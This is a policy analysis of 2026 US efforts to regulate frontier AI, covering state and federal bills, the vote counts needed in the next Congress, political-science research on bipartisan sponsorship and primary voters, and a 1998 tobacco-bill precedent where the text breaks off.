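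The timeline kept by the Better Utah Institute, an advocacy group, shows that the bill never reached the Senate, although Broadband Breakfast reported that it died there.

Fiefia had presented HB 286 partly as a child safety measure, and Trump's order had listed child safety among the subjects it would leave to the states. Mondaq's *White House AI Policy Update* noted that the administration opposed the bill anyway. McKell said the White House had raised national security concerns but did not explain them when reporters asked.

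House leaders did not hold a vote on HB 286, so there is no voting record of a Republican turning against it. A Democratic cosponsor would have had little power to force a vote, because Republicans controlled the chamber. Election spending played no part either, and for an opponent with influence over the leadership, a letter costs far less than a primary campaign.

Despite the White House's opposition, Fiefia beat a sitting Republican senator, Dan McCay, by 69.5 percent to 30.5 in the 23 June primary for a state Senate seat, and he is now senator-elect. Many things can decide a state legislative primary, so the margin doesn't measure support for his bill.

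### Byron Donalds in Florida

Byron Donalds, Trump's choice for governor of Florida, had much more financial support than Fiefia, including over $2 million from Leading the Future. He endorsed state AI regulations, breaking with both the White House and a major backer, and still won.

Donalds had less reason than a member of Congress to fear the network. It had supported him to repair its relationship with the White House, and attacking him would have undermined that effort. Public First Action was supporting him too. Preemption would also have taken power away from the office he was seeking.

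He has not yet had to act on his position, and a candidate who endorses state rules in general terms can later sign a weak bill or veto a strong one. For now, his case is better evidence that campaign support doesn't buy a politician's agreement than that Republicans will enact AI rules over the industry's objections.

### Federal bills with sponsors in both parties

Members of Congress have formed four notable cross-party partnerships on frontier AI. The table draws on Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* for the Hawley bill, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) for the two House bills, and Reuters' reporting in CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* for the Senate talks.

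| Bill and main partners | Main duties on developers | State laws | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Give the Energy Department detailed information on a frontier model before deployment | No reported preemption | No reported floor vote |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | Assess risks, report incidents, undergo independent audits, obey emergency orders from the Commerce Secretary | Preempts new state duties on the same subjects, but Trahan's rewrite would keep stricter state laws | In a House committee while Trahan rewrites it |
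| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | Keep the technical ability to shut systems down, obey shutdown orders after certain catastrophes | No reported preemption | Lieu plans to push it in the next Congress |
| Senate talks (Thune, Cruz, Klobuchar) | Design products to prevent catastrophic risks | Would block enforcement of state laws on some of those risks | No agreed bill |

Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in early January 2027 expires, and its sponsors must introduce it again.

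Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote one of the strictest of these bills, which has gained little visible support from its cross-party sponsorship. Under the bill, the Energy Department would consider how likely a model was to cause various "adverse scenarios". Reason, a libertarian magazine that dislikes the bill, interpreted it as allowing the department to nationalise a technology it judged too dangerous.

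Blumenthal was the only cosponsor Reason named for that bill. Hawley's GUARD Act, which would keep AI companion chatbots away from minors, had 12 cosponsors, four of them Republicans. Hawley attracted much broader support for a bill about children than for one about catastrophic risk. Cross-party sponsorship can therefore mean that a bill has wide appeal, or only that two senators on the edges of their parties agree.

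The Kill Switch Act is narrower and would let the Homeland Security Secretary decide when to order a shutdown. Its Republican sponsor, Nathaniel Moran of Texas, has become more involved in AI safety since introducing it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November he became co-chair of a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer, and that more than two dozen House members have joined.

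### The FRONTIER Act

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft in June 2026, supported by two more members from each party. It applied to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), these developers would have had to publish plans for managing risks that could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. Licensed auditors would have checked their compliance every six months, and violations would have carried fines of up to $1 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

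In return for these duties, the draft would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. The Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, both technology trade groups, supported the draft. Consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, criticised the preemption clause. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers, including Fiefia, also criticised the clause and warned that the industry would use it in court against state measures.

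The draft's bipartisan sponsorship didn't win over the Democrats who worked most closely on AI. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) notes that the co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". One co-chair, Ted Lieu, had led an earlier AI task force with Obernolte and would soon introduce the Kill Switch Act with Moran. Lieu was clearly willing to work with Republicans, so his objection must have been to the draft itself.

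Obernolte and Trahan then split their draft into separate bills. The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, kept the rules for the most advanced models. It would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model that presented "an imminent catastrophic risk", and bar states from imposing new requirements for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast observed that these requirements were the core of Fiefia's bill. The bipartisan federal bill might therefore have overridden a Republican's state law.

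The FRONTIER Act had five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), and 11 by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring. Trump began his public campaign against AI guardrails in between, so the increase counts against the idea that such coalitions collapse as soon as the president objects. But cosponsoring a bill that is stuck in committee is easier than voting for it against the president's wishes.

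House leaders never forced members to make that choice. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that by mid-September the House Science Committee had approved the parts of the package assigned to it, but none had reached the floor. The FRONTIER Act was still in the Energy and Commerce Committee. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker, said Congress "may need to do something" about AI but that guardrails already existed. On 16 September, 107 Democrats asked him to cancel a recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards.

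*Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) reports that Republican leaders had given no sign that they would extend the session, and that Obernolte did not publicly press them to. He doubted that a few more weeks in September would produce legislation, and hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December.

The election changed the bargain before any floor vote. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would leave stricter state laws in force. Politico reported that her version would also expand incident reporting and add audits for recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to develop its own successors largely without people. Lau and colleagues wrote that she might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

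The partnership was most strained after Trahan's party won control of the House, when neither sponsor had lost a seat to an AI super PAC. Trahan had needed a Republican partner while Republicans decided which bills reached the House floor, but from January she can get a bill through the House without one.

### The Senate talks

In the Senate, the Republicans involved included the majority leader, John Thune of South Dakota. He had worked on an AI bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, in an earlier Congress, and in 2026 the two tried to revive it with Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee. Thune controlled the Senate's agenda, so the bill was unlikely to fail for lack of a floor vote. He also thought the risks were real and said that guardrails for frontier models "make sense to me".

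On 14 September, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and he suggested he wouldn't sign new rules, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Thune had spoken to him privately a few weeks earlier and thought he was "not really dug in". He believed Trump's real complaint was about public paranoia and that Trump preferred to let companies work out how to secure their systems, as Kight (2026) reported in *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*. Thune was trying to keep his bill alive, so he may have described the president's views as generously as he could.

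Even so, Thune considered the bill's terms the main obstacle. His version made testing models before release voluntary for companies, while Democrats wanted it to be mandatory. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, also wanted to let the Commerce Department write AI rules, which Thune feared would give the executive branch too much power. Klobuchar was trying to recruit Cantwell and Chris Coons of Delaware as cosponsors before reintroducing the bill.

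The negotiators were considering a "duty of care", according to Reuters' sources. It would let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test their products. The negotiators also discussed letting the government block the release of unsafe models, subject to a challenge in federal court, but had not settled how far that power would go.

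By 29 September, the talks had stalled, and Cruz and Klobuchar agreed that the committee would not act before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said he was frustrated that the two sides still had no agreement. In November, he told the Associated Press that he hoped for common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*).

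This coalition had never agreed on a bill, so pressure did not break it up. Trump's hostility may have made Republicans less willing to accept mandatory testing, and Democrats may have expected better terms after the election. But the reported disputes were over testing and federal power. Fear of election spending is unlikely to explain them, because Thune does not face voters again until 2028, and Cruz not until 2030.

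### Whether Republican support meant weaker terms

Republicans' main condition for supporting the FRONTIER Act seems to have been preemption. The best evidence is that Trahan removed most of it within weeks of her party's victory and that Obernolte did not immediately follow her. While he was involved, the bill still placed substantial duties on developers, with compulsory audits and emergency powers to halt a model. In the Senate, Thune's conditions were voluntary testing, limits on rulemaking and some preemption.

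Hawley is the exception, since he led a bill that required evaluation before deployment. He and Blumenthal agreed from the start, so neither had to concede much. Sponsors have more difficulty winning enough Republicans to pass a bill, because most are warier of regulation than Hawley is.

Some of the strictest proposals of 2026 had no Republican lead sponsor. In September, the independent senator Bernie Sanders and the Democrat Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until Congress creates a new federal agency. A strict bill may discourage Republicans from joining, or its sponsors may never have wanted to bargain with them.

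Democrats can also weaken a bill without Republican help, as Hochul did with the RAISE Act in New York. Concessions don't necessarily satisfy the White House, which called HB 286 "unfixable" in a letter and gave Fiefia nothing to negotiate over. If Trump objects to any binding rules, Democrats who accept preemption or voluntary testing might gain a few Republican votes and still face a veto.

### The votes in the next Congress

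Democrats will take over both chambers in January 2027. Lau and colleagues reported that they have won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and will hold the Senate 56–44. Hakeem Jeffries is set to become speaker and Cantwell is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, so Republican leaders will no longer be able to keep a frontier AI bill off the floor. Senate Republicans can still filibuster such a bill, and Trump can veto it until January 2029.

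If every Democrat supports a bill and every member votes, the supporters need the following:

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed | Share of Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 | 0% |
| End debate in the Senate (cloture) | 60 | 56 | 4 | 9% |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 | 18% |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 | 25% |

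The Senate's Democratic total includes independents who caucus with the party. The House figures omit three seats. If Democrats won all three, they would need 28 Republicans, rather than 31, to override a veto.

Supporters could realistically aim for four Republican senators. Thune, Cruz and Hawley have all worked on frontier AI legislation with Democrats, so supporters would need only one more. But the senators would have to agree on a text, and Hawley's bill depends on compulsory evaluation before deployment, which Thune's version made voluntary.

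Democratic unity is also doubtful. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* notes that the party's members disagree about licensing, liability and taxation. Each Democratic vote lost would have to be replaced by another Republican one. A preemption clause that gained eight Republican senators but lost five Democrats would leave the bill with 59 votes, one short of the number needed to end debate, while a clause that gained four Republicans and lost nobody would be enough.

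A veto override would require many more Republicans to defy the president openly. Even if all 11 of the FRONTIER Act's cosponsors in November had been Republicans, they would have supplied only about a third of the 31 votes needed in the House. Besides a super PAC's advertisements, these members could face a primary opponent endorsed by Trump, and having a Democratic cosponsor would do nothing to prevent that endorsement.

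A bill on a related subject has drawn ample cross-party support in the Senate. On 9 November, senators voted 73–25 to advance an energy permitting bill that included protections for electricity customers from the costs of data centers, according to Crowell & Moring. But the vote was procedural, the bill's lead sponsor was a Republican, and lower electricity bills are easier for Republicans to support than audits of frontier models.

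Supporters could try to avoid a separate veto fight by attaching AI rules to legislation that Trump needs, such as the annual defence bill. Johnson and Jeffries have both supported adding restrictions on chip exports to this year's version. This approach failed for preemption in 2025, when the president was sympathetic but too few members of Congress backed it. In 2027, a frontier AI bill may have enough support in Congress but lack the president's.

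## Studies and experiments on bipartisan lawmakers and their voters

A Republican who helps Democrats pass a frontier AI bill in the next Congress will eventually face Republican primary voters. If those voters dislike cross-party work, having a Democratic partner makes the Republican easier to beat. Political scientists have separately measured how such partnerships affect a legislator's bills and the legislator's standing with voters, and the evidence of a benefit is stronger for the bills.

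### Cosponsors and success in passing bills

In *The Bipartisan Path to Effective Lawmaking*, Harbridge-Yong, Volden and Wiseman (2022) studied the public bills that members of Congress introduced between 1973 and 2016. For each two-year Congress, they calculated the share of each bill's cosponsors who came from the other party, then averaged those shares across each member's bills. The Alabama Republican Robert Aderholt, for example, introduced two bills in 2013–14 that attracted cosponsors. Democrats were two of the five cosponsors on one and two of the three on the other, so his score was 53 percent.

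They compared this share with a score for legislative effectiveness, which measures how far a member's bills advance toward becoming law and averages 1. Their models accounted for seniority, ideology, committee chairs, majority status and other advantages. They also compared each member's results across years, so the findings don't simply reflect some people being better legislators. When the share of cosponsors from the other party was about 19 percentage points higher, the effectiveness score was 0.08 higher in the House and 0.06 higher in the Senate, or 6 to 8 percent of the average score.

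Members' effectiveness rose with the share of their cosponsors who came from the other party, up to about half, and then fell. Most members were well below half. For an average House member, a 19-point drop in the share was associated with a 22 percent fall in effectiveness, and a 19-point rise with a gain of only 8 percent. The benefit was about as large in recent, polarised Congresses as in the 1970s, and it held for members of both the majority and the minority party.

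These are correlations, and the content of the bills could explain part of them. A member who replaces strict proposals with milder ones may attract more cosponsors from the other party and also pass more laws, even if the cosponsors do nothing to help the bills pass. Harbridge-Yong and colleagues found a similar pattern when they counted only major laws, so trivial bills don't explain it. But a major law can be a milder version of what its sponsor first wanted, as the RAISE Act was.

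Harbridge-Yong noted in Vanderbilt University's *Quantifying the power of bipartisan coalitions* (2023) that legislative inaction can suit conservatives who want to limit the size of government. A Republican who thinks the federal government should leave AI companies alone gains nothing from a partnership that makes an AI bill more likely to pass.

### Passing bills and surviving primaries

The effectiveness score contains no information about elections, and a member can pass many bills and still lose a primary. Harbridge-Yong and colleagues cite two contrasting findings. Nicholas Pyeatt found that in House primaries from 1956 to 2012, incumbents whose votes strayed from the party line were more likely to face competitive challengers. Sarah Treul and her coauthors found that more effective lawmakers faced less competitive primaries and did better in them.

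Bipartisan work could therefore hurt a member by making them look disloyal, and help by giving them laws to boast about. Harbridge-Yong and her coauthors suggest that the help may offset the harm, but they did not test this. The link between effectiveness and easy primaries may also have other causes. A senior member with money and local allies finds it easier to pass bills and to discourage challengers, whether or not voters care about the bills.

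Sponsors of AI bills face a further problem because a super PAC has the most reason to punish legislators who get strict bills passed, as Bores did in New York.

Neither finding is about sponsorship itself. Pyeatt's evidence is about votes, which party leaders can turn into tests of loyalty, whereas cosponsorships attract less attention. Testing whether bipartisan sponsorship protects a bill's supporters from election spending would require evidence about what happens to sponsors after they add a partner from the other party. These studies are closely related but don't provide that evidence.

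### Whether cosponsors stay and colleagues follow

Members who cosponsor a bill rarely vote against it later, according to research by William Bernhard and Tracy Sulkin that Harbridge-Yong and colleagues cite. This is some evidence that sponsors will stay with a bill under pressure. But leaders tend not to hold floor votes on bills that would embarrass their members, so the research may miss the cases where sponsors would have faced the most pressure.

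A few cosponsors from one party don't guarantee that the rest of the party will vote with them. Harbridge and Malhotra (2011), in *Electoral Incentives and Partisan Conflict in Congress*, classed a House bill as bipartisan if at least 20 percent of its cosponsors came from the party opposite the sponsor's. Among bills that reached a recorded vote between 1993 and 2000, only about a third of these bipartisan bills received a bipartisan vote, compared with 17 percent of other bills.

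*Bipartisan Political Brands* (Clarke and Byrnes, 2026), a study of the Problem Solvers Caucus, describes a recent failure of this sort. The caucus is a House group with nearly equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, and it has tried harder than most to make cooperation binding. It endorses a bill only if 75 percent of its members agree, including at least half from each party. Members who disagreed are then supposed to vote for the bill anyway. The rules also discourage members from campaigning for their own party's challengers to colleagues in the group.

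Nicole Malliotakis, a New York Republican and a vice chair of the caucus, sponsored a bill for a museum of American women's history, and the caucus endorsed it. Support within the group collapsed after a dispute over amendments, and the House defeated the bill on a strict party-line vote. Malliotakis resigned from the caucus. The group had a formal voting rule to hold its members together, but it evidently did not restrain them, even on a subject much less divisive than AI regulation. The caucus also has a rule on campaigning, which doesn't restrain super PACs.

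Members from competitive districts are the most willing to cosponsor across party lines. Harbridge and Malhotra measured how safe a district was by the vote its member's party had won in recent presidential elections. As that vote rose from 50 to 60 percent, the share of a member's cosponsorships that were bipartisan fell by about 6 points. For a typical member, who cosponsored 180 bills in a Congress, that meant about 11 fewer bipartisan bills. Jim Costa, a Democrat, represented an evenly divided district around Fresno, and 59 percent of the bills he cosponsored in 2005–06 were bipartisan. The figure for Barbara Lee, whose district in Oakland and Berkeley was 87 percent Democratic, was 24 percent.

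Members' rates of bipartisan cosponsorship also changed when the partisan balance of their districts changed. The bipartisan share of Ohio Republican Steve Chabot's cosponsorships rose from 41 to 55 percent as his district's Republican vote fell from 57 to 47 percent.

An AI bill's supporters may therefore find it easiest to recruit members from marginal seats. However, those members are also the most likely to lose for reasons unrelated to AI, so a coalition that depends on them could shrink after one bad election for either party.

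### Why legislators refuse deals

Some legislators vote against proposals they prefer to current law. In *Rejecting Compromise*, Anderson, Butler and Harbridge-Yong call such a proposal a half-loaf compromise because it moves policy only part of the way toward what the legislator wants. For instance, a member who wants a tobacco tax of $2 a pack might vote against raising it from $1 to $1.50.

These refusals are hard to count in real votes because nobody knows exactly what each legislator wants. In one survey, the three researchers asked 257 state legislators about a gas tax halfway between their state's current rate and the rate they considered ideal. The Institute for Policy Research's *Why Do Legislators Reject ‘Half-Loaf’ Compromises?* reports that 23 percent would have voted no, and that Republicans and members of the majority party were more likely to refuse. Across the book's surveys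 of state and city officials, the share who refused ranged from 13 to 23 percent.

Fear of voters was one of the best predictors of whether legislators would vote for a compromise. In *Legislators Reject Half-Loaf Compromises Because They Fear Voter Retribution* (2020), a chapter of the book, Anderson and her coauthors estimate that legislators who thought voters were very likely to punish them for compromising were 21 percent less likely to vote for a given compromise. Causation could partly run the other way, because legislators who dislike a deal may find it convenient to blame voters.

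Another chapter, *Primary Voters as the Source of Punishment* (2020), used in-person surveys to ask state legislators whether they feared general election voters, primary voters or campaign donors. They mostly feared primary voters. The chapter also examined votes in Congress from 2011 to 2015 and found that House Republicans were more likely to oppose compromise bills if their districts had more supporters of the Tea Party, a conservative movement that often threatened incumbents with primary challenges.

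Super PACs still matter despite this ranking, because they can pay to turn primary voters against a legislator. The surveys also came before the AI networks existed, and legislators may have been embarrassed to tell researchers that they feared donors. But if legislators worry mainly about primary voters, protecting a sponsor from super PAC spending would remove only part of the pressure, because a sponsor whose primary voters dislike the bill could lose to a challenger with little outside money.

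In a survey experiment, state legislators asked to imagine negotiating in a private meeting said they would be more likely to compromise than those asked to imagine a public one. Cross-party sponsorship, however, is public. Both partners put their names on the bill at the start, often before they have settled the details, and people who might run against them can see any later concession. Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's talks stalled before any of them had sponsored a text that a challenger could quote.

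The book also describes a bill that failed when its supporters asked for too much. In 2000, Chris Cannon, a conservative Utah Republican, introduced a plan to protect the San Rafael Swell, a large area of canyon country. Bill Clinton's interior secretary and local officials had agreed to it. Some environmental groups wanted full wilderness status for the land, and House members who shared their aims proposed stricter amendments. A moderate Republican, Sherwood Boehlert, saved the deal once by passing a milder substitute, 212 to 211. When the House then voted to ban off-highway vehicles from some of the land, Cannon withdrew his own bill. The area did not receive wilderness protection until almost twenty years later.

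Sarah Anderson, who had worked for Cannon, said in UC Santa Barbara's *A Recipe for Gridlock* that the failure had long puzzled her. That failure resembles the strain between Trahan and Obernolte over Trahan's revised bill, and neither required a super PAC to defeat anyone.

### Whether primary voters punish compromise

Legislators' fear that voters will punish them for compromising is partly justified. Anderson and her coauthors ran a survey experiment on a representative sample of the public (*Voter Punishment Is Rare but Real*, 2020). Most voters, including most primary voters, thought better of a legislator who supported a compromise. The exception was primary voters from the legislator's own party who opposed the particular deal. They approved of the legislator less and were less willing to vote for them.

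According to Anderson and colleagues, about a third of a legislator's primary voters fell into this group. The UC Santa Barbara article puts the share of voters who would support a primary challenger at about 15 percent, possibly because it counts the whole electorate. Even by the larger estimate, most primary voters remain on the legislator's side. But angry voters may be more likely to turn out, to volunteer for a challenger and to remember the vote. A legislator who makes many deals could also offend a different minority each time, until those minorities add up to a majority.

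The three researchers then compared primaries with general elections in *The Electoral Challenge of Balancing Primary and General Electorates* (2023). In July 2021, they showed respondents a made-up race between a senator and a challenger. The senator belonged to the same party as one of the respondent's own senators. The description listed three of the senator's votes, and the researchers randomly assigned whether the senator had voted the way the respondent wanted on all three issues or on none. Respondents then chose to vote for the senator, vote for the challenger or not vote.

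The analysis covered 10,953 voters. Agreeing with the voter on all three issues improved the senator's margin over the challenger by 89 percentage points in a primary and 53 points in a general election. The difference makes sense because primary voters can't choose by party. The effects were similar for Democratic and Republican incumbents.

Real campaigns would produce much smaller effects, because respondents had little other information and few voters know three of their senator's positions. For sponsors of AI bills, the relative size of the primary and general-election effects matters more. If primary voters oppose a bill by the same margin that general-election voters support it, the sponsor loses more in the primary than they gain in November.

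Anderson and colleagues used a 2016 survey of 64,600 people to compare the opinions of each senator's primary voters with those of the state's general electorate on 21 issues. Majorities of the two groups agreed in 72 percent of cases. Where they disagreed, primary voters were usually the more united group, and the researchers calculated that senators had more to gain by siding with primary voters in 84 percent of these cases. Senators' votes on those issues also followed primary voters' opinions more closely than the general electorate's.

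The paper cites research suggesting that incumbents who face a primary challenger from their party's ideological wing may adopt more extreme positions afterwards to discourage future challengers. Super PAC spending against a Republican sponsor could therefore lead the sponsor to lose interest in a bill or stop cooperating with Democrats, even if the sponsor wins the primary.

### How voters judge bipartisan politicians

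The experiments on compromise concern particular policies. Other experiments have tested whether voters like politicians who work with the other party in general, and the answer depends on how strongly voters identify with their own party.

Harbridge and Malhotra ran two experiments in a national survey of 1,000 people in October 2008. In one, they told some respondents that about 80 percent of the bills that became law had support from both parties, and told others that about 30 percent of the bills introduced had such support. Both statements were true. People who read the more partisan description had less confidence in Congress, whichever party they supported.

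The other experiment concerned individual members. Democrats evaluated Bud Cramer, an Alabama Democrat, and Republicans evaluated Steve LaTourette, an Ohio Republican, while each independent evaluated one of the two, chosen at random. According to Good Authority, a political science site, some respondents heard that the member had behaved in a partisan way in 2007, and others that he had been bipartisan in 2006. Again, both descriptions were accurate. Harbridge and Malhotra found that hearing about the member's bipartisanship made independents and weak partisans think better of him and strong partisans think worse of him.

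A sponsor could gain approval in the district as a whole but lose it among strong partisans, who are especially likely to matter in a primary. The experiment measured approval rather than votes, and it tested only two members, both moderate by their parties' standards. It also took place before the Tea Party and Trump changed Republican primaries. Strong partisans may dislike bipartisanship more now, or they may make an exception for AI because of populist anger at technology companies.

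*Compromise vs. Compromises* (Harbridge, Malhotra and Harrison), a working paper with three experiments, argues that people praise bipartisanship in the abstract but don't want their own representatives to compromise. That would explain how Congress can displease nearly everyone even when each member pleases their own supporters. Likewise, the large majorities who tell pollsters they want the parties to cooperate on AI may be imagining that the other party will do the compromising.

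Danielle Thomsen studied primaries directly in an experiment she described in an essay for the Social Science Research Council (SSRC). She surveyed 1,000 verified primary voters and showed them seven pairs of made-up candidates from their own party. The candidates' experience, age, gender and other traits varied at random. Each candidate was also described as more moderate than the party, more liberal or conservative than the party, often willing to work with the other side, or rarely willing to do so.

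Democrats preferred more liberal candidates and Republicans preferred more conservative ones. In both parties, candidates who often worked across party lines did worse than these candidates, but the penalty was smaller among Democrats. Democratic primary voters liked candidates who rarely worked with Republicans least of all, while Republican primary voters treated candidates about the same whether they worked with Democrats rarely or often.

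On this evidence, a Republican sponsor risks more by seeming not conservative enough than by cooperating with a Democrat. A Republican with a strong conservative reputation, such as Hawley, may therefore be able to sponsor a bill with a Democrat more safely than a moderate could. However, Thomsen gave each candidate only one of the four descriptions, so she did not test a conservative who also worked across party lines.

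She also told some respondents about gridlock in Congress and the harm it did, expecting this to make them more favourable to moderates, but their attitudes barely changed. Appeals to the value of bipartisanship are therefore unlikely to help a Republican sponsor whose views primary voters oppose.

### Whether voters notice

Voters can punish or reward a cosponsorship only if they hear about it. In *The Partisanship of Bipartisanship*, Westwood (2021) argues that what politicians say matters more than what they do, because constituents know very little about their representatives' positions. This helps explain why a public that likes compromise tolerates highly partisan politicians, who can vote with their party while talking about working together.

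If Westwood is right, a sponsor has some control over which voters learn of the partnership. A Democrat could say little about a Republican cosponsor during the primary, then advertise the partnership to independents in October. But opponents can also influence what voters hear. *Partisan Appeals to Bipartisanship* (2024) points out that when members claim bipartisan support for a bill, the minority party has an incentive to challenge the claim. In a Republican primary, a super PAC could name the sponsor's Democratic partner, especially an unpopular one, without mentioning the bill.

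Clarke and Byrnes tested whether a bipartisan label changes how people see real politicians. They told a random subset of 2,326 elected officials and politically engaged citizens that two lawmakers belonged to the Problem Solvers Caucus. This information could change where participants placed a lawmaker on the ideological scale, but it did not affect ratings of both lawmakers equally. In an earlier experiment by Clarke, a link to the conservative House Freedom Caucus moved perceptions by about four points on a 100-point scale, and a link to the moderate Blue Dog Democrats moved them by about six.

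Those changes are modest, and they came from a single fact, among people who follow politics closely. They are also changes in perceived ideology, so they don't show how many votes a label would win or lose. The uneven result suggests that some members can work with the other party without changing their reputation. That would make them safer recruits for an AI bill when they face a primary, but their support for it would do less to convince voters in November that they are moderate. Belonging to a caucus is also an ongoing commitment, whereas an AI bill may be one of a hundred or more that a member cosponsors in two years.

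### A Republican and a Democrat with the same AI bill

The 21 issues that Anderson and colleagues studied included guns, abortion, immigration and the minimum wage, but not AI. Their formula can still show how one bill could create different risks for its two sponsors. The change in an incumbent's margin from voting for a bill instead of against it is

*effect of agreement × (share of voters in favour − share against).*

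This example assumes that a vote on a single AI bill has a tenth of the effect that three votes had in the experiment. Agreement is then worth 8.9 points of margin in a primary and 5.3 in a general election. The levels of support are also invented, with 65 percent of general election voters favouring the bill in every district.

| Sponsor | Primary voters for and against | Change in primary margin | Change in general election margin |
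|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 80–20 | +5.3 | +1.6 |
| Republican whose primary voters narrowly favour the bill | 55–45 | +0.9 | +1.6 |
| Republican whose primary voters oppose the bill | 40–60 | −1.8 | +1.6 |

The Democrat gains in both elections. The Republican also gains in both if primary voters lean even slightly toward the bill, but if they lean against it, the primary loss exceeds the November gain. In a safe seat, the November gain hardly matters. None of these changes would defeat a secure incumbent, though a super PAC could enlarge them by making the bill a central issue.

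Popular support for AI rules protects a sponsor from losing votes over the bill itself. It does not protect the sponsor from the advertisements that the AI networks run in response, because those advertisements have mostly left AI out.

For a Republican, the most important unknown is whether primary voters would still support a bill after Trump condemned it. Partisans often take their opinions from their party. *The Influence of Partisan Motivated Reasoning on Public Opinion* describes an experiment that varied what people heard about each party's support for an energy law. Hearing about support that crossed party lines but fell short of a consensus changed how much party loyalty shaped people's reasoning, while hearing about a consensus between the parties did not.

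A frontier AI bill with a handful of Republican cosponsors is more like the divided case than the consensus case. If the result carries over, even a few Republicans, such as Moran and Obernolte, could help keep opinion on AI rules from splitting neatly by party. But an energy law is a familiar kind of policy, and a sitting president's attacks may be much more persuasive to Republicans than an endorsement in a survey. To test this for AI rules, researchers would need to tell one group of Republican primary voters about Trump's opposition, a second about Republican cosponsors, and a third about both.

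Democrats may also have an advantage on the issue that they would rather not share. A campaign-commissioned poll in four House districts reportedly found that voters trusted Democrats more than Republicans to hold AI executives accountable, by 7 to 10 points. Campaigns tend to release polls that help them, and four districts cannot represent the country. Voters could also trust Democrats more to hold executives accountable without wanting audits of frontier models. If the advantage is real, a Republican in a marginal district could reduce it by sponsoring a joint bill. The Democratic cosponsor would then be helping that Republican win reelection, which the Democrats' campaign committees might resent.

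The voters who answer these polls and the donors who finance super PACs have different interests. Most voters in each party could want safety audits while a few donors in both parties pay to stop them because they own shares in the companies that would be audited. If the bill's popularity made its sponsors harder to beat, the donors could spend more, especially if they feared the bill was about to pass.

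## Past cases: tobacco, climate, guns and infrastructure

Few members of Congress have faced primary voters after helping the other party pass an AI law, but many have faced them after helping it on tobacco, climate, guns or infrastructure. Most Democrats favoured the four bills discussed here, so the members who risked punishment for voting with the other party were Republicans.

Members of both parties wrote the gun and infrastructure bills together, and both became law. The climate and tobacco bills failed in the Senate. The climate bill had Democratic sponsors and received eight Republican votes in the House. The tobacco bill had a Republican sponsor, but Democrats came to favor it more than Republicans did.

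### Tobacco, 1998

John McCain, an Arizona Republican, introduced the tobacco bill in November 1997, according to ProPublica. It grew into a plan to raise at least $516 billion over 25 years from higher cigarette taxes, regulate tobacco more strictly and penalise companies if teenage smoking did not fall.

Republican leaders helped advance the bill at first. The tobacco industry was the party's largest donor of "soft money", the unlimited gifts that parties could then accept. The majority leader, Trent Lott, worried that Democrats would campaign on these donations if his party blocked the bill. Time magazine reported that Lott asked McCain to produce a bill in the Commerce Committee, which approved it 19–1. According to the Congressional Record (1998), McCain reminded his colleagues in June that the leadership had asked him to move a bill and had scheduled the debate.

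The cigarette companies had been willing to accept regulation on easier terms. In 1997 they reached a $368 billion settlement with state attorneys general that offered them immunity from some lawsuits. McCain's bill only capped their liability, at $8 billion a year, and gave the Food and Drug Administration more control than they had expected. The companies said it would bankrupt them and withdrew their support, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Defeat of Tobacco Bill*.

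They then paid for a national advertising campaign that described the bill as a tax increase. Time and CancerNetwork's *Senate Fails to Bring McCain Tobacco Control Bill to a Vote* put the campaign's cost at $40 million, while The Christian Science Monitor reported $50 million. McCain told the Senate he had heard $100 million. Health groups advertised in favour of the bill, but CancerNetwork reported that the industry overwhelmed them.

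Supporters tried to keep Republican support with amendments that cut taxes for married couples and funded anti-drug programmes. Democrats disliked the tax cut but accepted it to keep the bill alive. A motion for cloture, which ends debate, failed 43–56 on 11 June, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress*. Another failed 57–42 on 17 June, three votes short, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 105th Congress*. Democrats held 45 seats, so at least 12 Republicans voted for cloture after their leader had turned against the bill.

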